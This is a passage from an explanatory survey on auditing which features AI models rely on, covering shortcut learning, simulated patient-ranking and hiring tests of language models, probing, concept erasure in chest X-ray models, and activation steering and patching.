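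A model's stated reasons can suggest which attributes to test, but they can't replace the test. Arcuschin and colleagues found that adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's stated reasons included religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

### Whether the influence is warranted

Like an output attribution, a counterfactual test doesn't use the outcome, so on its own it can reveal excess influence only when the auditor already knows that the attribute is irrelevant. A hotel's position in a randomly ordered list can't affect a guest's stay, so the whole $12 advantage is excess. In two versions of the drug task, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute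 as their main reason in at most 0.3% of cases.

The environmental certificate is harder to judge. Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give it too much weight, but they judge this by how much human travelers care about certificates. To measure the certificate's predictive validity, they would need to know whether guests enjoy certified hotels more than uncertified hotels with the same rating and price.

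A name can be informative even when qualifications are identical. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) discusses an objection by James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, who showed that groups may differ in how much their unstated qualities vary. For example, two groups with the same résumé might be equally good on average, but the standard deviation of ability might be 1.5 times as large in one as in the other. If an employer wants someone above average by at least the less varied group's standard deviation, 16% of that group qualify, compared with 25% of the more varied group. If the bar is below average, more of the less varied group qualify. A difference in callbacks could then reflect a real difference in the chance of meeting the bar, although acting on it may still be illegal. To tell whether a model responds too strongly to a name or any other attribute,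 an auditor needs a predictive reference, such as the one Wu and Xiao used for their simulated patients.

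## How far do models depart from the evidence when the right weight is known?

Auditors who test a model on real cases have to estimate how much each feature should matter. In a simulation, experimenters write the rule that generates the outcomes, so they know the best weight for every feature and can compare it with the weight the model uses. Researchers have done this with networks they trained themselves and with off-the-shelf language models that read simulated cases in a prompt.

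### Predictivity and availability

Neural networks often favor one feature over another that predicts the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the background often covers more pixels than the bird, which may make the background more available.

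They generated cases with two underlying features. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right at most that often. The network received only a list of 100 numbers that mixed the two features. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to those numbers, by 64 in some tests. This doesn't change how well either feature predicts the label, so an ideal classifier would be unaffected.

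Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as a difference:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance measures whether a classifier's decisions agree more with a rule that uses only the shortcut or with one that uses only the core feature. It is computed on 900 cases that cover the combinations of the two features. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. A positive bias means that the shortcut has excess influence.

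When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favored the more available one. They also favored a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived which feature a very wide network with one nonlinear layer should favor. Let $a$ be a feature's scale in the input, and let $\mu$ be a number that rises with the feature's predictivity. Under several simplifying assumptions, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, though the derivation doesn't give how much more. Under the same assumptions, a linear network is equally sensitive to both. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04, so the nonlinear network should favor the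 less predictive feature once its scale is more than 1.24 times that of the other.

The same preference appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell waterbirds from land birds, and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, the model's accuracy on images where the bird and background didn't match fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or color from the background, improved accuracy on those images, which supports the explanation based on availability.

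A feature's predictivity still affects how much trained networks rely on it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also used images in which the researchers controlled the shortcut. ResNet-18 relied mostly on the foreground object when the shortcut (background or color) was weakly correlated with the label, and increasingly on the shortcut as that correlation rose.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend the two measures to existing image collections, where nobody has set the availability of each feature. They calculate availability from the *neural tangent kernel*, a table of how much a small training step on one case changes the network's output for another. A set of labels has high availability if it matches the patterns that the network learns fastest. In the bird images and a collection of celebrity photographs, the labels a network had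 learned from shortcuts were less predictive than the true labels but more available. They found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result is evidence about why networks learn shortcuts but doesn't provide a way to discover unknown ones. The measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

Their analysis of linear networks identifies another source of influence, which is how common a pattern is in the training data. Suppose the training cases form clusters whose centers are all at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. If a cluster contains a share $\pi$ of the cases and the average variance within clusters is $\sigma^2$, the size of the weight on that cluster's direction is

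$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the cases gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. These are the best linear weights for the training data, so the shortcut's influence isn't excessive by that standard. It becomes excessive when people use the model on a population where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The bias Hermann and colleagues measured is excessive even for the population the training data came from.

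### Language models ranking simulated patients

Wu and Xiao tested four off-the-shelf language models, not fitted to the outcome: GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.7-max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each prompt described two simulated patients using six, twelve or eighteen numeric fields with clinical-sounding names, and the model chose which patient to treat first. Two thirds of the fields always contributed to a patient's true risk. The rest were proxies, whose values shifted with a group label that the prompt never mentioned. Wu and Xiao varied how much the proxies added to true risk, starting from zero.

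In the main comparison, the prompt also listed eighty earlier patients with their risk scores. It didn't state which fields mattered or whether high values were good or bad, so the model had to infer this from the examples.

To measure the proxies' influence, Wu and Xiao took the patient with the higher true risk in each pair, the *target*. They gave the target the proxy values that the same person would have had in one group and then in the other, and left everything else unchanged. They also showed each version in both orders, so that a preference for the patient listed first would cancel out. The effect, averaged over $n$ pairs, is

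$$\widehat{\mathrm{PSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(s_{p,1} - s_{p,0}\big)$$

Here $s_{p,a}$ is the share of the two orders in which the model chooses the target in pair $p$ when the proxies come from group $a$, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. PSE stands for proxy-specific effect. The 99 pairs, each shown in two orders, give 198 comparisons per group, so an effect of 21 percentage points means that the model chose the target about 42 more times with one group's proxy values than with the other's.

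Wu and Xiao made the same replacements for two predictive references. The *full-information reference* uses the true weights and chooses the patient at higher risk. The *reference learner* is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same eighty examples given to the language model, so it shows how much influence that limited evidence supports. The table gives the effects with twelve fields, in percentage points. In the bottom row, the proxies account for about a third of the variance in true risk.

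| Proxies' contribution to risk | Full-information reference | Reference learner | Sonnet | DeepSeek | Qwen | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| Weak | 6 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| Medium | 17 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| Strong | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

When the proxies predicted nothing, neither reference used them, so the models' 21 to 29 points were all excess. As the proxies became more predictive, the learner's effect rose by 23 points, but the models' effects barely changed. Wu and Xiao summarize this by fitting a line:

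$$\mathrm{PSE}_{\text{model}} = \alpha + \gamma\,\mathrm{PSE}_{\text{learner}}$$

A slope $\gamma$ of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the learner does, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust. The slope averaged 0.05 (90% interval −0.04 to 0.13) across Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen and two sets of field names. GPT's answers varied more between runs. When Wu and Xiao averaged two new runs, GPT's slope was 0.28, and its effect for useless proxies was 21 points instead of 29.

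An influence that hardly changes will come close to a rising reference at some point, as DeepSeek's does in the bottom row.

The models appear to have learned little from the examples. When the proxies were useless, DeepSeek ranked 34.3% of the pairs wrongly with no examples and 33.8% with eighty. Qwen's error rose from 35.9% to 37.9%. The reference learner's error was 2%. In a separate check with six fields, where the prompt stated the scoring weights, Sonnet's error was close to zero and the proxies had no effect. Sonnet could therefore apply the right weights when it was given them, but could not infer them from the table.

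Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 4.6, which had to classify cases in a single response without tools. They re-expressed each of 31 datasets with different numbers of columns. The language model became less accurate as columns were added, while eight standard statistical methods stayed level or improved. The model had little trouble finding and copying a column that contained the answer among as many as 60 others, so it could read the columns but struggled to combine them. An excess in a wide table may therefore come from a general failure to learn the weights rather than from anything specific to fields that track a group.

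### Labels, names and the form of the evidence

A model that hasn't learned the weights may rely on a simple assumption, such as that larger numbers mean sicker patients. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bins and labeled them either as "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and in each version the eighty examples used the same labels as the new patients.

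| Model | Effect with ordered labels | Effect with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Ordered labels had more influence than arbitrary codes in all four models, although DeepSeek's interval includes zero. This matters for fairness because the proxies rise with group membership, so a model that reads higher levels as greater need will favor one group without any information about who belongs to it. Income bands and neighborhood deprivation scores can have the same property. Qwen still had an effect of 10 points with arbitrary codes, so the display doesn't explain the whole effect.

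When the prompt included no examples, renaming useless proxies from biomarkers to terms such as "community health index" lowered the effect by 20.7 points in Sonnet and 6.6 in DeepSeek. The prompt stated that higher values meant greater severity, but a higher community health index suggests less need. The drop could therefore reflect a sensible reading of the name, trained caution about social characteristics, or both. When the proxies did predict risk, the same renaming left Sonnet 10 to 12 points below the full-information reference.

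Wu and Xiao also adjusted the eighty examples so that each useless proxy had exactly zero correlation with the risk scores. Sonnet's effect was still 22 points with biomarker names. When they raised the correlation to 0.4, Sonnet's effect increased by 12 points and the learner's by only 2. The learner's effect stayed small because the proxies added little once the other fields were known, so Sonnet may have been responding to each proxy's correlation with the scores rather than to the information it added. This explanation is tentative because the correlations also rose across the rows of the main table, where Sonnet's effect hardly changed.

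The form of the evidence matters even in a problem with a single feature. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models evidence about a biased coin. If every bias is equally likely at the start, an ideal observer who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses predicts heads with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 0.50 chance of heads on the next toss. After one more head, the predictions should become 0.60 and 0.51, because the longer record carries more weight. Li and colleagues used this change to calculate how many new tosses each model's existing belief counted as. A record of 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed every toss, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64. When models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the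 record counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either format. An auditor should therefore test a model with the reasoning settings its users have, since results from quick answers may not apply to answers that follow longer reasoning.

### A test with hospital records

Wu and Xiao ran another test with Sonnet on public records of patients with diabetes from US hospitals. Sonnet chose which of two discharged patients to call first. The outcome rule came from a regression that predicted readmission within thirty days from nine fields, such as the number of medications and earlier emergency visits. Two other fields, who paid for the patient's care and where the patient was admitted from, served as proxies and had no weight in the rule. Wu and Xiao replaced the values in these two fields with ones typical of similar patients of another race, without showing race to the model.

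Across 1,200 pairs, this replacement changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the reference learner. The replacement moved the patient into or out of the category for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and self-paying patients in only 42 of the 1,200 targets, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of that distinction. The result is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet ignores who pays.

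They therefore added a positive control that changed every target's payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid. They also gave the Medicaid category a weight in the outcome rule, which raised the full-information reference to 10.4 points. Sonnet's choices changed by 40.3 points, almost four times the reference. The control changed other things too, including the strength of the replacement, so it doesn't explain the earlier result. But it does show that the average can be near zero even when a feature has a large influence, if the replacements rarely change that feature.

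### Why accuracy missed the problem

Ranking accuracy depends on the weights of all the fields together, so models with similar accuracy can make mistakes for different reasons. With the social names, useless proxies and no examples, Sonnet ranked 30.8% of the pairs wrongly and DeepSeek 30.3%, but the proxies changed Sonnet's choices by −1 point and DeepSeek's by 16.

A model's accuracy can also improve when its choices hardly change. Qwen's error fell by 15 points as the proxies went from useless to strongly predictive. To test whether Qwen had responded to the new evidence, Wu and Xiao scored its choices from the condition with useless proxies against the correct rankings from the condition with strong ones. This accounted for 12 of the 15 points, so most of the improvement came from a change in the correct rankings that happened to suit Qwen's existing weights.

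Sonnet's influence and error didn't move together even when only the examples changed. With six fields, two sets of examples produced similar errors, 27.3% and 25.8%, but opposite effects, +10.1 and −8.1 points. Across Sonnet's conditions, the correlation between excess error and influence, adjusted for the number of fields, was 0.26, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.56. The two were still related within a condition, where the pairs that Sonnet ranked wrongly tended to be the ones where the proxies changed its choice.

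### Recognizing a cue without using it

Models can also identify a feature without using it. In one test from *What Counts as Evidence?*, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. Separately, they asked which version of the fact it accepted, then swapped the two records and asked again.

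| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choice when records were exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

The benchmark doesn't treat any of these responses as correct, because the conflict remains unresolved. But the sources' records provide a simple reference if there are only two possible answers and nothing else favors either one. If one source is right 7 times in 8 and the source contradicting it is right half the time, the odds are 7 to 1 in favor of the first source's version. To give the most probable answer, a model should always choose the better source's version, so swapping the sources' records should change its choice every time. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol shows no gap and Qwen3.8-27B falls short by 100 points,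 even though both identified the better source almost perfectly.

Changing the prompt reduced the shortfall in some models. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Organizing the same facts as a record made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 1 point. As with the patients, the differences didn't show up in accuracy, since all three models answered correctly every time when the prompt included a trusted record that settled the disagreement.

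### Choosing a predictive reference

Whether influence counts as excess or shortfall depends on the predictive reference. With strong proxies, DeepSeek's effect was 6 points below the full-information reference, which uses the true rule, but only 2 below the reference learner. For an auditor concerned with how patients will fare, the true rule is the better standard, because wrong weights affect patients the same way whatever their cause. The learner is a fairer standard for judging how well the model used the information in its prompt, since nobody can recover the exact weights from eighty noisy examples.

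The learner can also make mistakes. With eighteen fields, chance patterns in the examples led it to give useless proxies an effect of −5 points. It also had an advantage over the language models, because Wu and Xiao had built in the correct assumptions that risk is a weighted sum of the fields and that the noise has a particular size. An auditor with real data can't be sure of either assumption, and should try several kinds of learner to see whether the verdict changes.

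The language models also had the field names. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that meaningful names help language models predict numbers from less data. A doctor who sees a high "inflammation composite" would probably consider it a bad sign before seeing any statistics, so it may be reasonable for the field to have some influence when the prompt contains no examples, even if the simulation has made the field useless. A reference that ignores names counts the use of this background knowledge as an error. This objection is weaker once the prompt contains eighty examples, which were enough for the learner to rank 98% of the pairs correctly.

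Studies of human decisions deal with the same problem. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) uses an ideal agent who knows the process that generates the data to calculate the best achievable performance. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) derives the best decision from the agent's prior beliefs, the information it receives and the rule that scores its choices. Wu and Xiao did not specify a scoring rule when they asked which patient the model would prioritize. So a model could in principle put a patient first for reasons other than risk, such as poor access to care, and this would count as excess relative to the reference. Asking which patient has the higher risk score would remove the ambiguity.

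A reference can also take account of what a particular model is able to perceive. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, images or both. In the simplest version of their reference, the best weight for text is

$$w_{\text{text}} = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}$$

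where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's answers when it has only that source. If the variance is 1 for text and 4 for images, text should get 80% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but combined text and images inefficiently, another case in which high accuracy hid poor weighting. This kind of reference doesn't penalize a model for reading images badly, only for trusting them too much or too little. That suits a study of how models reason, but a hospital would also need to know how often the image readings are wrong.

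### Do the results carry over?

Wu and Xiao describe their simulation as a simplified prediction task. The naming test used one vocabulary, and the hospital test covered one model and one dataset. The study didn't test people, so we don't know whether doctors would respond to ordered labels the same way. When Wu and Xiao generated two more simulated populations, however, the main excess reappeared for DeepSeek and Qwen in all 16 conditions with useless proxies.

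The size of the effect is less certain. Many of DeepSeek's choices changed when the same two patients appeared in the opposite order. Among pairs where the order made no difference, the effect fell from 24 points to about 3. Wu and Xiao point out that these pairs differ from the full set, perhaps because one patient is clearly sicker. In a later DeepSeek release, the effect was about 6 points lower when measured with twenty sampled answers per prompt instead of one.

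Real proxies may also be weaker than simulated ones. The simulated proxies explained 7% to 43% of the variation in group membership, while the administrative fields in the real diabetes records explained only 1.5% of the variation in race. A model that gave such fields too much weight would still make worse decisions, but the errors would fall less heavily on one racial group. The hospital test was also only partly realistic. It used real patients, but its outcomes came from a rule that set the payer's weight to suit the experiment, so it can't show whether the payer predicts readmission in those hospitals.

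Evidence from real texts suggests that language models can also give features the wrong weight outside simulations, where no experimenter has set the weights. Laubrock asked research models to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones, using reviews whose status was known. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that feature's correlation with truthfulness was only 0.03. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single feature, which had a correlation of −0.33. The same models therefore gave one feature too much weight and another too little.

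Results from one test shouldn't replace a test of the system people will use. In a six-field version of their simulation, Wu and Xiao measured how inaccurate an audit would be if its prompts differed from those in use. Leaving out the proxies understated their effect by about 14 points, and using the other set of field names understated it by about 8. Reweighting the test cases to resemble the intended population could not recover the effect of fields the audit had left out.

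## Can a model's internal states show which features it uses?

An auditor who has a copy of the model can also look inside it. A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer produces an *internal state*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every word or word fragment in the prompt. The auditor can record these numbers, test what information they contain, and overwrite them to see whether the answer changes.

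### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from an internal state. To find out whether a hiring model's states contain information about bookshelves, an auditor would do the following:

1. Run the model on many videos with known backgrounds and record the state after one layer.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the state whether there is a bookshelf, leaving the model itself unchanged.
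3. Test the regression on new videos.

The usual measure of a probe's success is its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random case with the property higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear probe's weights also give the direction in which a state would have to move to look more like the state for a video with a bookshelf.

A model's internal states contain so many numbers that a probe can find patterns that exist only in its training cases. Laubrock trained probes to tell AI texts from human ones and tested each probe on texts whose source was not in its training data, so recognizing a topic couldn't help. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance. Laubrock also fitted classifiers to simple word frequencies, without any internal states, and they did as well as the probes or better. A successful probe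 may therefore have found only information that was easy to get from the input.

### Information that is present but unused

Suppose the last internal state of a hiring model has two numbers, $h_1 = x + z$ and $h_2 = x - z$, where $x$ represents skill and $z$ represents the bookshelf. If the final step averages them, the score is $x$, because the bookshelf cancels out. A probe can still recover the bookshelf perfectly by halving $h_1 - h_2$. If the final step used only $h_1$, the score would be $x + z$, and the probe would be just as accurate. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether the bookshelf influences the score.

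Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this argument about race in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Earlier researchers had predicted patients' race from the states of models trained to detect disease, and had warned that such models might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues reply that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race. And it is necessary only for the last state, from which the model computes its answer by a weighted sum, because earlier layers could use information in a form that a linear probe can't find.

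The 2021 preprint *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* tested the probe itself by applying it to four research networks with different training. The table gives the preprint's AUCs for telling each group from the other two on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays.

| Training of the network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
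| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe predicted race about as well from the internal states of a network trained on photographs as from those of the disease models. The photograph network had never seen an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis.

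Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the original, which suggests that race information added little. They also plotted the main directions in which the internal states varied, and found that disease and race mostly lay along different directions. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the models used race, but that their plots could miss a weak connection. One disparity remained after they balanced the test patients for age and disease rates: the model detected 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 78% in White patients. The joint training and the plots could not explain this disparity, because neither tested whether removing race information from the original model changed its diagnoses.

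### Erasing a concept

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from the internal states of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it.

The simplest way to erase a property is to remove the part of the state that lies along the property's direction. With $h$ for the state and $u$ for a direction of length 1,

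$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

In the example above, removing the bookshelf's direction turns both numbers into $x$. The score that averages them stays at $x$, while the score that uses only $h_1$ changes from $x + z$ to $x$. Erasure therefore distinguishes the two models, which the probe could not do.

Removing one direction may leave traces of the feature along others. The auditor can train a new probe on the edited states, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. A later method, LEACE, removes every linear trace at once by making the average state the same for all groups.

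Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose the state is $(x, z)$, the score is $x$, and skill and bookshelf each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. People with bookshelves are more skilled on average, so the direction between the average states with and without a bookshelf points partly along skill. Removing that direction turns the score from $x$ into $0.74x - 0.44z$. The original score never used the bookshelf, but an auditor who saw this change could conclude that it did. When features are correlated, erasure is closer to measuring indirect influence, which Adler and colleagues measured by removing the traces of one feature from all the others.

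In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied erasure to 230,697 X-rays from one US hospital. They recorded the states of six research image models and subtracted whatever a linear regression could predict from a patient attribute. They then trained a new classifier on the edited states to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart.

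| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Fall in the classifier's AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in hospital records explained about half of the variation in these falls. Among yes-or-no attributes, the probe's accuracy explained less than 1% more of the variation. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each erasure, so their method resembles refitting without a feature. It measures how much useful information the states lose, and a classifier trained before the erasure could depend on race more than this measurement indicates. The ranking of attributes was nearly the same in all six models, as one would expect if it reflected the data more than the model.

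The erasure was also incomplete. A more flexible classifier could still recover sex from the edited states with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. But when Kim and colleagues used a nonlinear erasure method on five attributes, sex and race still had the smallest effects.

Other researchers see a closer link between encoding and harm. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) also found demographic information in disease models for several kinds of medical image, and concluded that encoding it leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) tests for this link by correlating how strongly models encode an attribute with how unfair they are. In Kim and colleagues' data, however, erasing race reduced the average performance gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. The results may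 differ because Kim and colleagues kept general image models fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, whereas the 2024 study trained whole networks to detect disease, which gives them more opportunity to learn shortcuts. Something else could also cause both encoding and unfairness, so a correlation between them is weaker evidence that a model uses the attribute than a successful erasure would be.

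### Removing race and gender from résumé screeners

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a form of erasure to change how off-the-shelf language models screen résumés. They worked as follows:

1. They ran each model on short invented decision scenarios that signaled a person's race or gender. These scenarios were separate from the résumés used in the test.
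2. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average state from the other's and rescaled the difference to get a direction $u$.
3. They found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every state to the midpoint, for race and gender together.

For a single direction, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

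Plain erasure sets the state's component along the direction to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. This left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, but moving the state to the midpoint instead avoided the problem. Shuffling a feature can cause similar trouble by creating cases that a model has never learned to handle.

Before the edit, interview rates for the same résumé differed by up to 11 percentage points between Black and White candidates when the prompt included realistic details about the company. After the edit, differences by race and gender were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the directions it used came from other signals. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college rather than responding only to its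 prestige.

The table shows the edit's side effects and each model's change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The interview rates are averages over all candidates in the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
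| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That probably doesn't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups have rates 12 points apart, giving both the same rate, anywhere between the two, changes the average by at most 6 points. The edit may also have changed how strict the model was with everyone. Nobody has job performance data for these candidates, so the test can't show whether the edited models choose better employees. The edit aims for zero influence, which is a fairness standard rather than a predictive reference.

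### Encoding and readout

In Brunswik's lens model, a line joins each cue directly to the judgment, because researchers can't observe what happens in between. Laubrock divides this link into two steps: *encoding*, from the features of a text to the model's internal state, and *readout*, from that state to the answer. If a model gives a valid feature too little weight, either step could be the cause. A probe can help identify which, because it tests encoding without depending on the answer.

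Laubrock studied six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Laubrock used sensitivity, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$, to measure how well probes and the models' answers separated the two kinds of text. Here $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the texts tend to be ranked the wrong way round.

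The probes' median $d'$ was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and above 0.99. The models' own answers were often near chance or below. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain this, because it would affect all the texts alike and leave their ranking unchanged.

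Post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. When Laubrock included two more versions of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but $d'$ fell with every version in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is therefore better established as an average than for any particular model and kind of text.

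Laubrock examined the faulty readout with a lens-model analysis of the chat messages, using 34 properties of the texts as cues, and calculated matching, $G$. In four post-trained models, $G$ was between −0.49 and −0.61, so their answers weighted the cues roughly opposite to the cues' validity. Three of the four treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although these were more common in the human messages.

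Post-training helped on another task, in which the models had to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of the OLMo 2 base model had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and those of the Apertus base model had −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised these to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. Two other base models already answered perfectly.

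The training data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text was by an AI. The experiment with 2,000 labeled news texts provides more direct evidence. After training on those texts, the model's answers about chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the original model. After training with random labels, the correlation was 0.04. The training seems to have connected the answer to information that the model already encoded, even though that information was misleading for chats.

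Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to a statement in the prompt about how many of the texts were by an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of answering "AI" by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.77$$

if nothing else changes. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, a shortfall. In five of the six post-trained models they rose by 3.67 to 10.93, an excess. The size of the excess is uncertain because it depended on the wording. Gemma 3 4B's increase fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

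### Steering and patching

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the state, $h' = h + \alpha u$, and measuring how the model's answer changes. An auditor could move a video's state toward the states of videos with bookshelves and see whether the score rises. Moving a state in almost any direction may have some effect, so the auditor also needs to try control directions.

Laubrock moved the states of texts along the direction from human to AI writing and compared the effect with that of 100 control directions. In 6 of 17 tests, the effect was larger than for nearly all the controls, and in all 6, moving a text toward AI writing made the model more likely to answer "human". Laubrock points out that this is little independent evidence of a reversed readout, because the direction came from the average states at the position where the model produces its answer. If the answers to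 AI texts already lean toward "human", moving along that direction will reproduce the pattern. Moving the states at an earlier layer would be a better test. The steps were also large enough to push between 23% and 52% of the texts outside the normal range of states, where the model's response may be a poor guide to its usual behavior.

*Patching* avoids invented states by copying real ones from one run to another. An auditor could run a video with a bookshelf and the same video without it, copy the state at one layer from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the difference in score this reproduces. Repeating the test at different layers and positions shows where the bookshelf's influence passes through the model. Laubrock instead copied states between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model while both processed the same prompt. The share of the difference that a patch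 transfers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

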